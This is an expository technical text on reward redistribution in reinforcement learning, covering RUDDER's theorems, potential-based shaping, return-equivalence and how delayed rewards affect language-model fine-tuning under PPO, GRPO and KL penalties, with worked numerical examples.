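# Reward redistribution in reinforcement learning: spreading a delayed return over time steps and tokens

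## Why delayed rewards are hard to learn from

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards that follow its choices, without being shown the right ones. The reward often comes late. A chess program learns whether it won only after the last move, and a language model working on a mathematics problem may get a single mark, right or wrong, for an answer thousands of words long. Credit assignment means working out which earlier choices were responsible for such a reward.

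Reward redistribution is one approach to credit assignment. It divides the total reward of an attempt among its steps, so that the learner gets a signal close to the choices that mattered. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) named the idea and developed its theory in *RUDDER*, and researchers now use it to fine-tune language models. It is useful only if the best behaviour under the original reward is still the best after the division, and if it can tolerate errors in the learned model that usually divides the reward. This section introduces the basic terms and describes how learners cope with delayed rewards without redistribution.

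### States, actions and returns

At each step, the learner, called the agent, observes a state (a description of its situation) and chooses an action. The environment responds with a new state and a reward, which may be zero. The agent's policy, written $\pi$, gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. One complete run is an episode, and the return is the sum of its rewards. Many formulations shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, but work on the theory of redistribution mostly uses $\gamma = 1$, so that a reward counts the same whenever it arrives. An optimal policy has the highest expected return.

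This arrangement is a Markov decision process (MDP) if the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward, regardless of earlier history. Delayed rewards make this condition harder to meet, because if a reward at the end depends on the agent's first action, every state in between must include a record of that action.

The value $v(s)$ of a state $s$ is the expected sum of rewards from that state onward when the agent follows its policy. The action value $q(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows its policy. The advantage, $q(s,a) - v(s)$, is how much better action $a$ is than the policy's average in that state. A critic is a second network, trained alongside the policy, that estimates these values.

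### A key, a coin and a door

A small invented example shows the difficulty. The agent first chooses whether to take a key. A fair coin flip then adds 2 to the final reward or subtracts 2 from it. Finally, the agent chooses whether to open a door. Taking the key and opening the door adds 10 to the reward, but doing only one of them adds nothing. The agent receives the whole reward at the end, and the state records the result of the coin flip and whether the agent has the key.

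Suppose the agent chooses at random. After it takes the key, four returns are equally likely: 12 (coin up, door open), 2 (coin up, door shut), 8 (coin down, door open) and −2 (coin down, door shut). Their mean is 5, which is the action value of taking the key. Their variance is 29, with 4 from the coin and 25 from the agent's later choice at the door. If the agent leaves the key, the return is 2 or −2, with mean 0. The starting state therefore has value 2.5, and taking the key has an advantage of 2.5 over the policy's average.

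An agent that has just started knows none of this and has to estimate it from episodes. There are two standard ways.

Monte Carlo estimation runs each episode to the end and averages the returns that followed a given action in a given state. With a fixed policy, the average is correct in expectation but noisy. After $n$ episodes in which the agent took the key, the estimate has variance $29/n$, so reducing its standard error to 0.5 takes 116 such episodes. Arjona-Medina and colleagues write the general rule as a recursion. With no discount, the variance of the return after an action is the sum of the variance of its immediate reward, the variance of the next action value, and the expected variance of the return from the next action onward. Randomness later in the episode therefore adds variance to the estimate for the first action, even if that action had no influence on it.

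Temporal difference learning does not wait. After each step it moves the old estimate a fraction $\alpha$, the learning rate, towards the reward just received plus the current estimate for the next step:

$$\hat q(s,a) \leftarrow \hat q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \hat q(s',a') - \hat q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

The update includes randomness from only the next step, so its variance is lower. But the estimate is biased, because the next estimate is wrong early in training.

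When the only reward comes at the end, the bias takes time to disappear. If all estimates start at zero, the learning rate is 0.1, and the agent takes the same route in every episode, the first episode changes only the estimate for the last step, to 0.1 of the reward. In the second episode, the estimate for the step before it rises to 0.01 of the reward. The estimate for the fifth-to-last step stays at zero until the fifth episode, when it rises to $0.1^5$, or one hundred-thousandth, of the reward.

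### Two theorems on delay

Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved a theorem about each weakness. The theorem on temporal difference learning assumes that all estimates start at zero, every reward before the end is zero, and the learning rate is below 1. The estimate for an action $k$ steps before the reward then becomes non-zero in the $k$-th episode at the earliest, and its first non-zero value is $\alpha^k$ times the reward.

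Eligibility traces, a common remedy, let one reward update many earlier steps at once, with a weight that is multiplied by $\lambda$ for each step back. The exponential dependence on the delay remains, because the theorem covers every $\lambda$ below 1. With the usual choice of 0.9, a step one hundred places back gets a weight of about 0.00003.

The RUDDER paper concludes from this that the number of updates temporal difference learning needs to correct its bias grows exponentially with the delay. The theorem doesn't support a claim that strong, because it bounds only the first update. In the fixed-route illustration above, the estimate five steps back passes half the reward in episode 47, and the estimate ten steps back does so in episode 97, so the number of episodes needed grows roughly in proportion to the delay. The paper's conclusion is meant for agents that take different paths each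 time, where information travels back less directly.

Their theorem on Monte Carlo estimation describes how far the noise from one late event spreads. It assumes that each state belongs to one time step, that states at neighbouring time steps connect at random, and that each state has an average of $c$ possible predecessors, where $c$ is small compared with the number of states at that step. Randomness at a single state then adds variance to the estimates of about $c$ states one step earlier, $c^2$ two steps earlier, and so on. The total number of affected states grows exponentially at first, then linearly once nearly every state at a step is affected. With 1,000 states per step and three predecessors each, the formula gives about 3, 9, 27, 77, 206 and 462 affected states at the first six steps back, and the number per step then levels off near 940.

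The count includes states that the noise barely affects. For example, a state from which the agent has a 1 per cent chance of reaching the noisy one inherits only 1 per cent of its variance. Still, in grid-world experiments with delays of 5 to 30 steps, Arjona-Medina and colleagues report that the number of action values with a variance above a fixed threshold rose exponentially with the delay.

In a task called The Choice, learning times grew with the delay, but less than exponentially. Only the first action affects the expected return, and a random walk afterwards adds noise to a reward that arrives at the end. Monte Carlo learning needed about 10,900 episodes on average to solve the task at a delay of 10 steps and 56,900 at a delay of 40. Q-learning, a temporal difference method, needed about 66,100 and 466,500 with eligibility traces. Making the delay four times as long therefore multiplied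 the number of episodes by roughly five for Monte Carlo and seven for Q-learning. If the number for Q-learning had kept growing exponentially at its rate between delays of 10 and 20, it would have passed a million at 40.

### Learning the policy directly

Many methods, including those now standard for language models, adjust the policy itself. The policy gradient is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters $\theta$ so as to raise the expected return:

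$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t G_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Bigr]$$

Here $G_t$ is the sum of the rewards that follow the action at step $t$. Each action becomes more or less probable depending on this sum. When the only reward arrives at the end, $G_t$ is the same for every step, so the formula weights all the actions in an episode equally.

In one episode of the key-and-door example, the agent picks up the key, the coin adds 2, and the agent leaves the door shut, so the return is 2. Practitioners usually subtract a baseline, such as the average return, from the return because this reduces the noise without changing the expected gradient. With the average of 2.5 as the baseline, both actions get a weight of −0.5. The update therefore discourages taking the key, even though that action's advantage was +2.5. It discourages leaving the door shut by the same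 amount, although that action's advantage was −5.

Such errors cancel over many episodes, so delay in this setting increases the number of samples needed but does not by itself bias the gradient. A critic can reduce that number by estimating a separate advantage for each step, but a critic trained with temporal differences introduces the bias of that method. Redistribution aims to reduce the number of samples by changing the rewards.

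### Text generation as a decision process

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, describe this as an MDP without discounting. The state is the prefix (the prompt and all the tokens so far), the action is the next token, and the policy is the model's probabilities over tokens. The transition is deterministic because the new token is added to the end of the prefix. The episode ends when the model produces an end-of-sequence token, and every reward before that step is zero. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the last token alone cannot serve as the state because it lacks the history that the Markov condition requires.

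One can also treat the whole response as a single action. *CPGD* (2025) describes this response-level process alongside the token-level one. The state is the prompt, and the episode lasts one step. This removes the delay, but it also removes any way to tell a useful sentence from a harmful one within the same response.

The token-level process differs from the grid worlds of the RUDDER theory in two ways. First, all the randomness after a given token comes from the model's own later choices, which correspond to the door, and nothing corresponds to the coin. Second, the state contains the full history, so each prefix has exactly one predecessor ($c = 1$). The noise from a late event therefore reaches only one estimate per step back, and the exponential spread in the Monte Carlo theorem does not arise.

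Long responses to the same prompt soon diverge, so a language model rarely visits the same prefix twice. Estimating a prefix's value by averaging returns over repeated visits therefore requires deliberately generating several continuations from it. A critic has to generalise to prefixes it has never seen, and Han and Hu say that token advantages are often difficult to estimate because doing so requires learning such a value function.

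The environment is also no longer deterministic once a model uses tools or browses the web. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes this case as a separate process in which an action is a whole turn, the environment's response is random, and the agent sees only part of the state.

### Where a language model's reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model on their preferences. The reward model is a network that gives each whole response one score, which is the delayed reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model assigns this score once the response is complete or reaches the length limit.

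Developers normally combine the score with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the model's token probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the model before this training. The penalty keeps the policy close to text that the reward model can score reliably. Many implementations apply it at every token, so part of the training signal is immediate even though the score is delayed.

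Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a policy-gradient method that became standard for language models through RLHF. A critic estimates an advantage for each token, and PPO multiplies it by the ratio of the token's new probability to its probability when the model generated it. PPO also clips this ratio to a narrow band around 1, so moving a token's probability beyond the band in the direction the advantage favours does not improve the objective any further.

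Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not use a critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and in its original form divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is used as the advantage for every token in the response. If two of eight answers are correct, and a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, each token of a correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each token of a wrong one about −0.58. If the first 3,000 tokens of a wrong answer were sound, they still get about −0.58 each.

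This equal treatment has some theoretical basis. Han and Hu show that replacing each token's advantage with the whole response's reward leaves the expected gradient of the PPO-type objective unchanged, provided that no ratios are clipped. However, it increases the variance of the gradient estimate, as in the example of the key and the door. Zhang calls the method a crude approximation, but one that works for shorter episodes.

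Episodes have become much longer. According to Zhang, a typical RLHF response or the solution to a school-level arithmetic problem is about 500 tokens long. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained on checked answers, averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. In one set-up for repairing software, agents used about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task, and the only reward was success or failure at the end.

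## When redistribution keeps the optimal policies

Changing the rewards can change what an agent learns to do. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that if the redistributed rewards add up to the original return in every possible episode, the policies that were optimal under the original rewards are also optimal under the new ones. Their proof applies to the expected undiscounted sum of rewards, but some common ways of training on redistributed rewards maximise something else.

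### Definitions

Redistribution can break the Markov condition. For example, if a rule divides each episode's return equally among its steps, the reward at the first step depends on what the agent does at the last one. Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore work with what they call sequence-Markov decision processes (SDPs), a wider class that includes every MDP. In an SDP, the next state still depends only on the current state and action, and the policy still depends only on the current state, but the reward may depend on any part of the episode.

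Two SDPs are return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. They are strictly return-equivalent if every sequence of states and actions also has the same expected return in both. The strict definition uses expected returns because a reward can be random even when all the states and actions are known.

In the key-and-door example, suppose we add 1 to the return whenever the coin lands up and subtract 1 whenever it lands down. The agent cannot influence the coin, so every policy keeps its expected return and the original and modified problems are return-equivalent. They are not strictly return-equivalent, because the return of every episode has changed.

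A reward redistribution is a fixed procedure that takes each sequence of states and actions and spreads either its actual return or its expected return over the steps. Spreading the expected return removes any noise in the final reward that the sequence does not explain. Individual shares can be negative or larger than the whole return. A redistribution is causal if the expected share at each step depends only on the states and actions up to that step. The main redistribution in the RUDDER paper is causal, unlike equal division, because its shares depend only on the current state-action pair and the one before it.

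### The proof

Let $\tau$ be one complete sequence of states and actions, $P_\pi(\tau)$ the probability that policy $\pi$ produces it, and $G$ the sum of its rewards. The expected return of the policy is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_\tau P_\pi(\tau)\,\mathbb{E}[G\mid\tau]$$

The probability $P_\pi(\tau)$ is a product of the environment's transition probabilities and the policy's action probabilities. Redistribution changes neither, so a given policy produces each sequence with the same probability before and after. By definition, redistribution also preserves $\mathbb{E}[G\mid\tau]$. Every term of the sum therefore stays the same, so every policy keeps its expected return and the optimal policies do not change.

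The same argument proves a stronger result than the theorem. Every policy keeps its expected return, so the full ranking of policies and the differences in return between them stay the same. The exact policy gradient also stays the same, because $J$ is the same function of the policy's parameters. Redistribution changes only how easily an agent can estimate that gradient from samples.

Both premises can fail in practice. The first fails if the agent observes its own rewards. A network with memory that receives the last reward as an input may act differently when rewards arrive at other times. The definition of an SDP excludes this case, because the policy depends only on the state. The second premise fails if a learned model produces shares that do not add up to the return. An error of the same size in every episode does not change the ranking of policies. But if the model overrates one kind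 of episode by 0.3, every policy gains 0.3 each time it produces such an episode, and the ranking can change.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues note that the optimal policies also stay the same if the new expected return is a strictly monotonic function of the old one. The function has to be increasing, since a decreasing one would reverse the ranking of policies. Applying such a function to the return of each episode, rather than to the expected return, can change which policy is best. For example, a policy that always returns 5 is better than one that returns 0 or 8 with equal probability, which averages 4. After squaring each return, the averages are 25 and 32, so the second policy is better.

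### Potential-based shaping

The best-known guarantee of this kind is almost two decades older than RUDDER. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied reward shaping, in which a designer adds extra rewards to guide the agent. In potential-based shaping, the designer attaches a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to each state. It might measure how close the state is to the goal. The extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

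$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Ng and colleagues proved that adding this reward preserves the optimal policy, as does multiplying all rewards by the same positive number. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the decision process, any other added reward may lead to suboptimal policies.

The subtraction makes the method safe. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) recalls that earlier experimenters had given agents a bonus for reaching some area without penalising them for leaving it, so the agents could collect more reward by repeatedly returning. With potentials, the agent loses the bonus when it leaves. If there is no discount, any loop back to the same state adds exactly zero reward.

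Over a whole episode with states $s_0,\dots,s_N$, the intermediate potentials cancel. Each one enters with a plus sign when the agent arrives and with a minus sign, at the same discount, when it leaves. Only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\gamma^i\bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{i+1})-\Phi(s_i)\bigr]=\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The agent cannot change where it starts, so $\Phi(s_0)$ does not affect which policy is optimal. But Grześ shows that the potential of the final state can change the optimal policy, because the agent can influence where the episode ends. In his example, the agent moves from a starting state with potential 0 to one of two goals. The first gives a reward of 0 and has potential 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has potential 10. With shaping, the return is $1000\gamma$ for the first goal and $100+10\gamma$ for the second, so the agent prefers the wrong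 goal whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

His remedy is to set the potential to zero at whatever state ends the episode, even if the episode ends because of a time limit. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the last shaping reward to zero instead, but that only moves the problem back a step, because the states just before the goals can also have different potentials.

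Potentials may also change during training, particularly if the agent learns them. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) pointed out in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that the existing proofs assumed fixed potentials. Grześ reports that learning with changing potentials is possible under mild conditions, and he extends his analysis to that case. A change in potential can stop the terms in the telescoping sum from cancelling. If a state has potential 3 when the agent arrives and 5 when it leaves, the agent gains 3 and loses 5 (without a discount), so the visit lowers the return by 2. The terms still cancel if the agent uses the same value for its arrival and departure, even if the potential is different on the next visit.

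### Shaping as a special case of redistribution

Arjona-Medina and colleagues count shaping as a special case of redistribution. If the potentials at both ends of an episode are zero, the extra rewards sum to zero, so adding them to the original rewards only moves reward between steps. The paper gives two ways to arrange this. One is to add a new initial state and a new final state with zero potential. The other is to subtract from every potential the constant

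$$c=\frac{\Phi(s_0,a_0)-\gamma^T\Phi(s_T,a_T)}{1-\gamma^T}$$

where $T$ is the last step and the potential may depend on the action as well as the state. This second way has two problems. If episodes end in different places, $c$ differs between them and is not a constant. It is also undefined at $\gamma=1$, which the rest of the theory assumes. The extra states avoid both problems.

Conversely, any causal redistribution whose shares are not random is a form of potential-based shaping, with a potential that depends on the whole history of the episode. The potential is the running total of the new rewards minus the old ones. This total starts and ends at zero, and its change at each step is the change in that step's reward. The dependence on history reconciles redistribution with the converse that Ng and colleagues proved, which concerns potentials that depend on the state. In text generation,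 the state is the full prefix, so every such redistribution is ordinary potential-based shaping without a discount.

Two extensions of shaping let the potential depend on the action. Look-ahead advice adds $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t,a_t)$ to the reward, and look-back advice adds $\Phi(s_t,a_t)-\gamma^{-1}\Phi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$. Both preserve the return if the potentials at both ends of the episode are zero, but they differ in how the agent can use the resulting action values.

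With look-ahead advice, the extra rewards from step $t$ onward sum to $-\Phi(s_t,a_t)$, which differs between actions. Suppose two actions are worth 5 and 3 and have potentials 4 and 1. Their new values are 1 and 2, so an agent that picks the higher value picks the worse action. To choose correctly, the agent has to add each action's potential back before comparing the values. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that look-ahead advice cannot be used directly to select the best action. With look-back advice, the sum depends only on the previous state and action, which are already fixed, so the values of all current actions shift by the same amount and keep their order.

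### Discounting and credit weights

The theorem's guarantee applies to undiscounted totals, and it is easy to lose without changing any total. Suppose an agent chooses between A, which returns 1, and B, which returns 0.8, and its actions in the four steps that follow make no difference. A redistribution places 20 per cent of A's return at the choice (0.2) and the rest at the end (0.8), but 90 per cent of B's return at the choice (0.72) and the rest at the end (0.08).

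| How the agent values the choice | A | B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the shares, no discount | 1.00 | 0.80 | A |
| Original reward at the end, discount 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.52 | A |
| Sum of the shares, discount 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.77 | B |
| Share at the choice alone | 0.20 | 0.72 | B |

With a discount of 0.9, A ranks first under the original reward but B ranks first after redistribution, because most of B's reward then arrives early. Whether the order reverses depends on how many steps separate the shares. If the second share came only one step after the choice, the discount would have to be below about 0.72 to reverse the order.

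To correct for the discount, a reward moved $k$ steps earlier must be multiplied by $\gamma^k$. In the example, this shrinks the two early shares to 0.13 and 0.47 and returns the discounted totals to 0.66 and 0.52, so A is first again. In *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) delay rewards to build test problems for agents with memory, and they divide a reward by $\gamma^k$ for a delay of $k$ steps. Neither correction is needed when training without a discount.

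The last row of the table shows a different mistake, which removing the discount does not fix. The agent weights each step by its own share and ignores the later shares. If the policy chooses A with probability $p$, the gradient that favours A is proportional to $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the weights for A and B. When the weight is the sum of the current and later shares, the difference is $1-0.8=+0.2$, and the policy moves towards A. When the weight is the first share alone, the difference is $0.2-0.72=-0.52$, and the policy moves towards B until it almost never chooses A. A's remaining 0.8 is credited to later actions that have no effect. Subtracting a common baseline doesn't help, since it cancels in the difference.

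Using the share alone keeps the optimal policies if the expected sum of later shares is the same for every action available in a given state. RUDDER is designed to make the expected future reward zero, which is one way to meet this condition.

Without a discount, summing the later rewards keeps the optimal policies for every causal redistribution. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that strictly return-equivalent problems have the same expected total after any partial sequence of states and actions. At step $t$, the redistributed rewards from earlier steps are fixed, so the expected sum of the remaining rewards is the expected total minus a number that is the same for every action, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

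Without causality this reasoning fails, even though the theorem about optimal policies still holds. In the key-and-door example, a rule could wait until the end of the episode and then assign the entire return to the first step. Every episode would keep its total, but when the agent reaches the door, later rewards sum to zero whether it opens the door or not, so it learns nothing about that choice. Weighting every action by the whole episode's return would still work, but it would bring back the noise that redistribution was meant to remove. Rules that divide a finished response's score by attention or Shapley values may have the same problem, since they can use later tokens to set the share of an earlier one.

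### What the theorem leaves open

Redistribution that keeps the optimal policies the same does not guarantee that an agent finds one. RUDDER learns action values while training the network that divides the return. Arjona-Medina and colleagues say that this joint process can be proven to converge under standard assumptions, but that convergence to an optimal policy is difficult to prove because learning may settle at a stable point that is not optimal.

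The theorem doesn't establish how redistribution affects learning speed either. Leaving the whole reward at the end counts as a redistribution, but it doesn't make learning faster. Redistribution can also slow learning. For example, moving all immediate rewards to the end keeps the optimal policies the same, provided the state then includes a running total of the reward so far, but the agent now faces the difficulties of a delayed reward.

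Wang and colleagues tested how delaying rewards affects learning. They first extended return-equivalence, with essentially the same proof, to problems in which the agent may not observe the full state. In one task, the agent saw 256 independent random numbers and had to say which of eight intervals each belonged to. They trained agents with PPO for a million steps, ten times per setting, and performance fell as the delay grew. In CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, they found no steady decline. So how much a delay hurts learning depends heavily on the task. The first result may also overstate the effect of delay alone, because at their discount of 0.9, the correction for discounting makes a reward 2.3 times as large when it arrives eight steps late, and larger rewards can themselves disturb learning.

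With shaping, learning speed depends on the potential. Arjona-Medina and colleagues argue that shaping can remain exponentially slow because it keeps the original delayed reward, but this applies to poorly chosen potentials, not to shaping in general. They also mention that shaping with the exact value function can bring the expected future return to zero. The last shaping reward then subtracts the value of the final state, which cancels the delayed reward on average. However, the designer would need to know the values in advance.

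A fixed potential changes how the agent learns, even though the best policy stays the same. Suppose one Q-learning agent starts with all its estimates at zero and receives shaped rewards, while another starts with its estimates equal to the potentials and receives the original rewards. From the same experience, both make the same corrections, so their estimates always differ by $\Phi(s)$. The potential therefore acts like a different initial guess. It affects which actions the agent tries first, which states it visits and how soon it finds a good policy.

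Non-Markov rewards cause a further problem for methods, such as temporal difference learning, that rely on the Bellman equation, which sets the value of an action equal to its expected immediate reward plus the expected value of what comes next. Suppose the redistributed reward at each step is the change in the agent's expected return since the previous step, and two roads with expected returns of 4 and 12 can both lead to a junction with an expected return of 10. The agent then receives +6 when it arrives from the first road and −2 when it arrives from the second. A critic given only the junction as input can at best learn an average of the two, and that average shifts whenever the policy changes how often the agent takes each road. Temporal difference updates then carry the error back to the value estimates for both roads.

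This problem does not arise in language models if the redistribution is causal, meaning that each token's share of the return depends only on the prefix and the token itself. Since the prefix contains every earlier token, the rewards are then Markov, and a critic can use the Bellman equation. If a token's share depends on later text, the critic can at best learn an average over the possible continuations.

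### Rescaled totals under a KL penalty

The theorem is about policies that maximise the expected return. A language model in RLHF usually maximises the expected score minus a KL penalty, so a change to the reward that is harmless in one setting may matter in the other. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) treats this as a general issue: the paper catalogues which transformations of a reward leave which derived objects the same. For redistribution, a short calculation is enough. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the objective is

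$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[G]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. The penalty depends on the two models' probabilities and not on the score. If redistribution preserves the total score of every response, both terms stay the same for every policy, and so does the optimum. This also holds when developers charge the penalty token by token without a discount, because the logarithms of the token probability ratios add up to that of the whole response.

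Rescaling the totals, however, can change the optimal policy. For a given prompt, the policy that maximises this objective gives each response $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{G(y)/\beta}$, so multiplying all totals by a positive number $c$ has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $c$. Adding the same constant to the total of every response to a prompt has no effect, because the constant cancels when the probabilities are normalised.

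Suppose A and B are now the only two responses to a prompt, with scores of 1 and 0.8, and the reference model produces A 5 per cent of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, the best policy produces A about 28 per cent of the time. Doubling every total raises this to about 74 per cent. Without a penalty, the best policy would always produce A, because A has the higher score both before and after the doubling.

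Such a change can happen by accident. If a developer adds potential-based shaping to the final score, and the potential of the finished response is that same score, the total becomes $2G-\Phi(s_0)$. This is Grześ's error of leaving a non-zero potential at the end of the episode. It doubles the reward and subtracts a constant for each prompt, which doesn't change the optimal policies unless there is a penalty. In that case, doubling the reward halves the penalty's effective strength, so the policy moves further from the reference model than the developer intended.

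Scaling rewards by a different factor for each prompt makes the KL penalty uneven. The original form of GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which multiplies reward differences by 2 when four of eight answers are correct and by about 3 when only one is. If the KL penalty is a separate term with a fixed $\beta$, it is effectively about a third weaker for the harder prompt. If the factor varies between responses to the same prompt, the ranking can change even without a penalty. For example, halving only A's total lowers it to 0.5, below B's 0.8.

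## The redistribution that leaves no future reward to expect

A rule that leaves the whole return at the end keeps the optimal policies but doesn't help the agent. Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore look for a redistribution that removes the delay, so that once the agent has acted and received its reward, the rewards still to come average zero. Their opening example is a watch repairer who must decide whether a certain brand of watch is worth repairing. Delivery costs arrive later and vary. If the repairer knows the average delivery cost and books it at the time of the repair, the expected later cost is zero, and the average of the booked costs is enough to make the decision.

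### Two theorems

Let $R_t$ be the redistributed reward for the action at step $t$, and let $T$ be the last step. The expected future reward after that action is

$$\kappa_t=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_{k=t+1}^{T}R_k \,\Big|\, s_t,a_t\Bigr]$$

The sum leaves out the immediate reward $R_t$, so the action value in the redistributed problem is the expected immediate reward plus $\kappa_t$. In the original key-and-door problem, an agent that chooses at random receives no reward when it takes the key, and $\kappa$ at that step is 5. A redistribution is optimal if $\kappa_t$ is zero after every state and action. "Optimal" here refers to the delay, not the agent's behaviour, so even a poor policy has an optimal redistribution.

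Theorem 2 in the paper identifies the rewards that achieve this. It assumes that the original problem is an MDP whose only reward comes at the end, and that each redistributed reward depends only on the current state and action and the previous ones. With $q^\pi$ for the action values of the original problem, the redistribution is optimal for policy $\pi$ exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}[R_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1},s_t,a_t]=q^\pi(s_t,a_t)-q^\pi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

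Nothing comes before the first action, so its reward is its whole action value.

For the proof, write $h_t$ for the left-hand side. Redistribution preserves the expected total after any partial sequence. In the original problem, that total is $q^\pi(s_t,a_t)$, because the agent receives nothing before the end. Therefore

$$q^\pi(s_t,a_t)=h_0+h_1+\dots+h_t+\kappa_t$$

If $\kappa$ is zero at every step, subtracting the same equation for step $t-1$ leaves $h_t$ equal to the difference of the two action values. Conversely, if the rewards are these differences, those after step $t$ add up to $q^\pi(s_T,a_T)-q^\pi(s_t,a_t)$, because the terms in between cancel. The average of $q^\pi(s_T,a_T)$ over all continuations is the expected final reward, which is $q^\pi(s_t,a_t)$, so $\kappa_t$ is zero. The same argument works if the sum stops earlier, so each later reward has an expected value of zero on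 its own.

Theorem 3 gives the average reward for an action when the agent could have reached the state in several ways:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_t\mid s_t,a_t]=q^\pi(s_t,a_t)-\psi(s_t),\qquad \psi(s_t)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[q^\pi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\mid s_t\bigr]$$

The offset $\psi$ depends only on the state, because the policy chooses $a_t$ using only $s_t$, so the choice gives no further information about how the agent reached that state. The offset therefore shifts the values of all actions in a state by the same amount, which preserves their ranking and advantages. Since $\kappa$ is zero, the agent can estimate these advantages by averaging immediate rewards.

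The agent can collect its episodes with a different policy, such as one that explores more. This changes how often it reaches a state from each previous step, and therefore the offset, but the immediate rewards still measure the action values of the policy used for the redistribution. Arjona-Medina and colleagues compare the result to a contextual bandit, a problem in which the agent observes a situation, makes one choice and receives its reward immediately.

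### The key and the door, redistributed

For the agent that chooses at random, taking the key has an action value of 5 and leaving it has a value of 0. At the door, the action value is the final return, because nothing random remains. The differences give this split:

| Episode | Return | Reward for the first choice | Reward for the second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key, coin up, door open | 12 | 5 | 7 |
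| Key, coin up, door shut | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| Key, coin down, door open | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Key, coin down, door shut | −2 | 5 | −7 |
| No key, coin up | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| No key, coin down | −2 | 0 | −2 |

Each row adds up to the true return, and the second reward averages zero whether or not the agent takes the key. The agent now receives exactly 5 when it takes the key and 0 when it doesn't, so one episode of each is enough to compare the two choices.

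The policy gradient improves in the same way. In the episode where the agent took the key, the coin came up and the door stayed shut, the original return gave both actions a weight of −0.5. The redistributed rewards are 5 and −3. The average reward is 2.5 in the start state and 2 at the door, and subtracting these averages leaves weights of +2.5 and −5, the exact advantages of the two actions.

However, the redistribution has only moved the noise to the second reward, which after taking the key has a variance of 29, as much as the whole return had before. An agent that adds later rewards to the first one gets the original returns back, with all their noise. It gains only if it stops adding them, which is safe because $\kappa$ is zero. Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues (2022), in *Align-RUDDER*, a later version of the method that learns from a few demonstrations, say that a smaller $\kappa$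 reduces the variance of Monte Carlo estimates. That doesn't follow in general, because $\kappa$ is an average, and rewards that average zero can still vary widely.

### Optimal for one policy only

The action values in Theorem 2 depend on the policy, so an optimal redistribution may stop being optimal as the agent learns. Suppose the agent learns to always open the door when it has the key. The old redistribution still gives a reward of 5 for taking the key, but the second reward is now 7 or 3, with a mean of 5, so $\kappa$ after taking the key has risen from 0 to 5. The action value of taking the key is now 10, so the optimal first reward for the new policy is also 10. The second reward is then 2 or −2, depending only on the coin.

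The old split still keeps every episode's total, so the optimal policies don't change, but it can mislead an agent that looks only at immediate rewards. Suppose the first room also contains a purse that gives a reward of 7 and ends the episode. The purse is better than the key for an agent that opens the door half the time, but the key is better by 3 for one that always opens it. The old split still assigns 5 to the key and 7 to the purse, so the agent keeps choosing the purse until someone recomputes the split.

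RUDDER therefore changes its redistribution gradually during training. Choosing the action with the highest immediate reward improves on the policy that the current redistribution is based on, and a new redistribution is then used to evaluate the improved policy. Policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method, alternates between evaluation and improvement in the same way.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues also describe two ways to correct a split that is not optimal. One is to estimate $\kappa$ by temporal difference learning and pay the agent

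$$R_t+\kappa_t-\kappa_{t-1}$$

where $\kappa$ counts as zero before the first action and after the last. The corrections cancel over an episode, as in potential-based shaping. For the agent that always opens the door, the first reward becomes 5 + 5 = 10, and the second becomes 7 − 5 = 2 or 3 − 5 = −2, which is the new optimal split. But $\kappa$ is itself an expected delayed reward, so estimating it brings back the original difficulty, though on a smaller scale if the split is nearly optimal.

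The other correction adds later rewards with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ at each step. With $\lambda=0.5$, the key's average value is 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, just enough to exceed the purse's. A larger $\lambda$ recovers more of the missing reward but also adds more noise. Ordinary Q-learning also avoids the error because it adds the value of the best next action, so its estimate for the key is 10 even with the old split.

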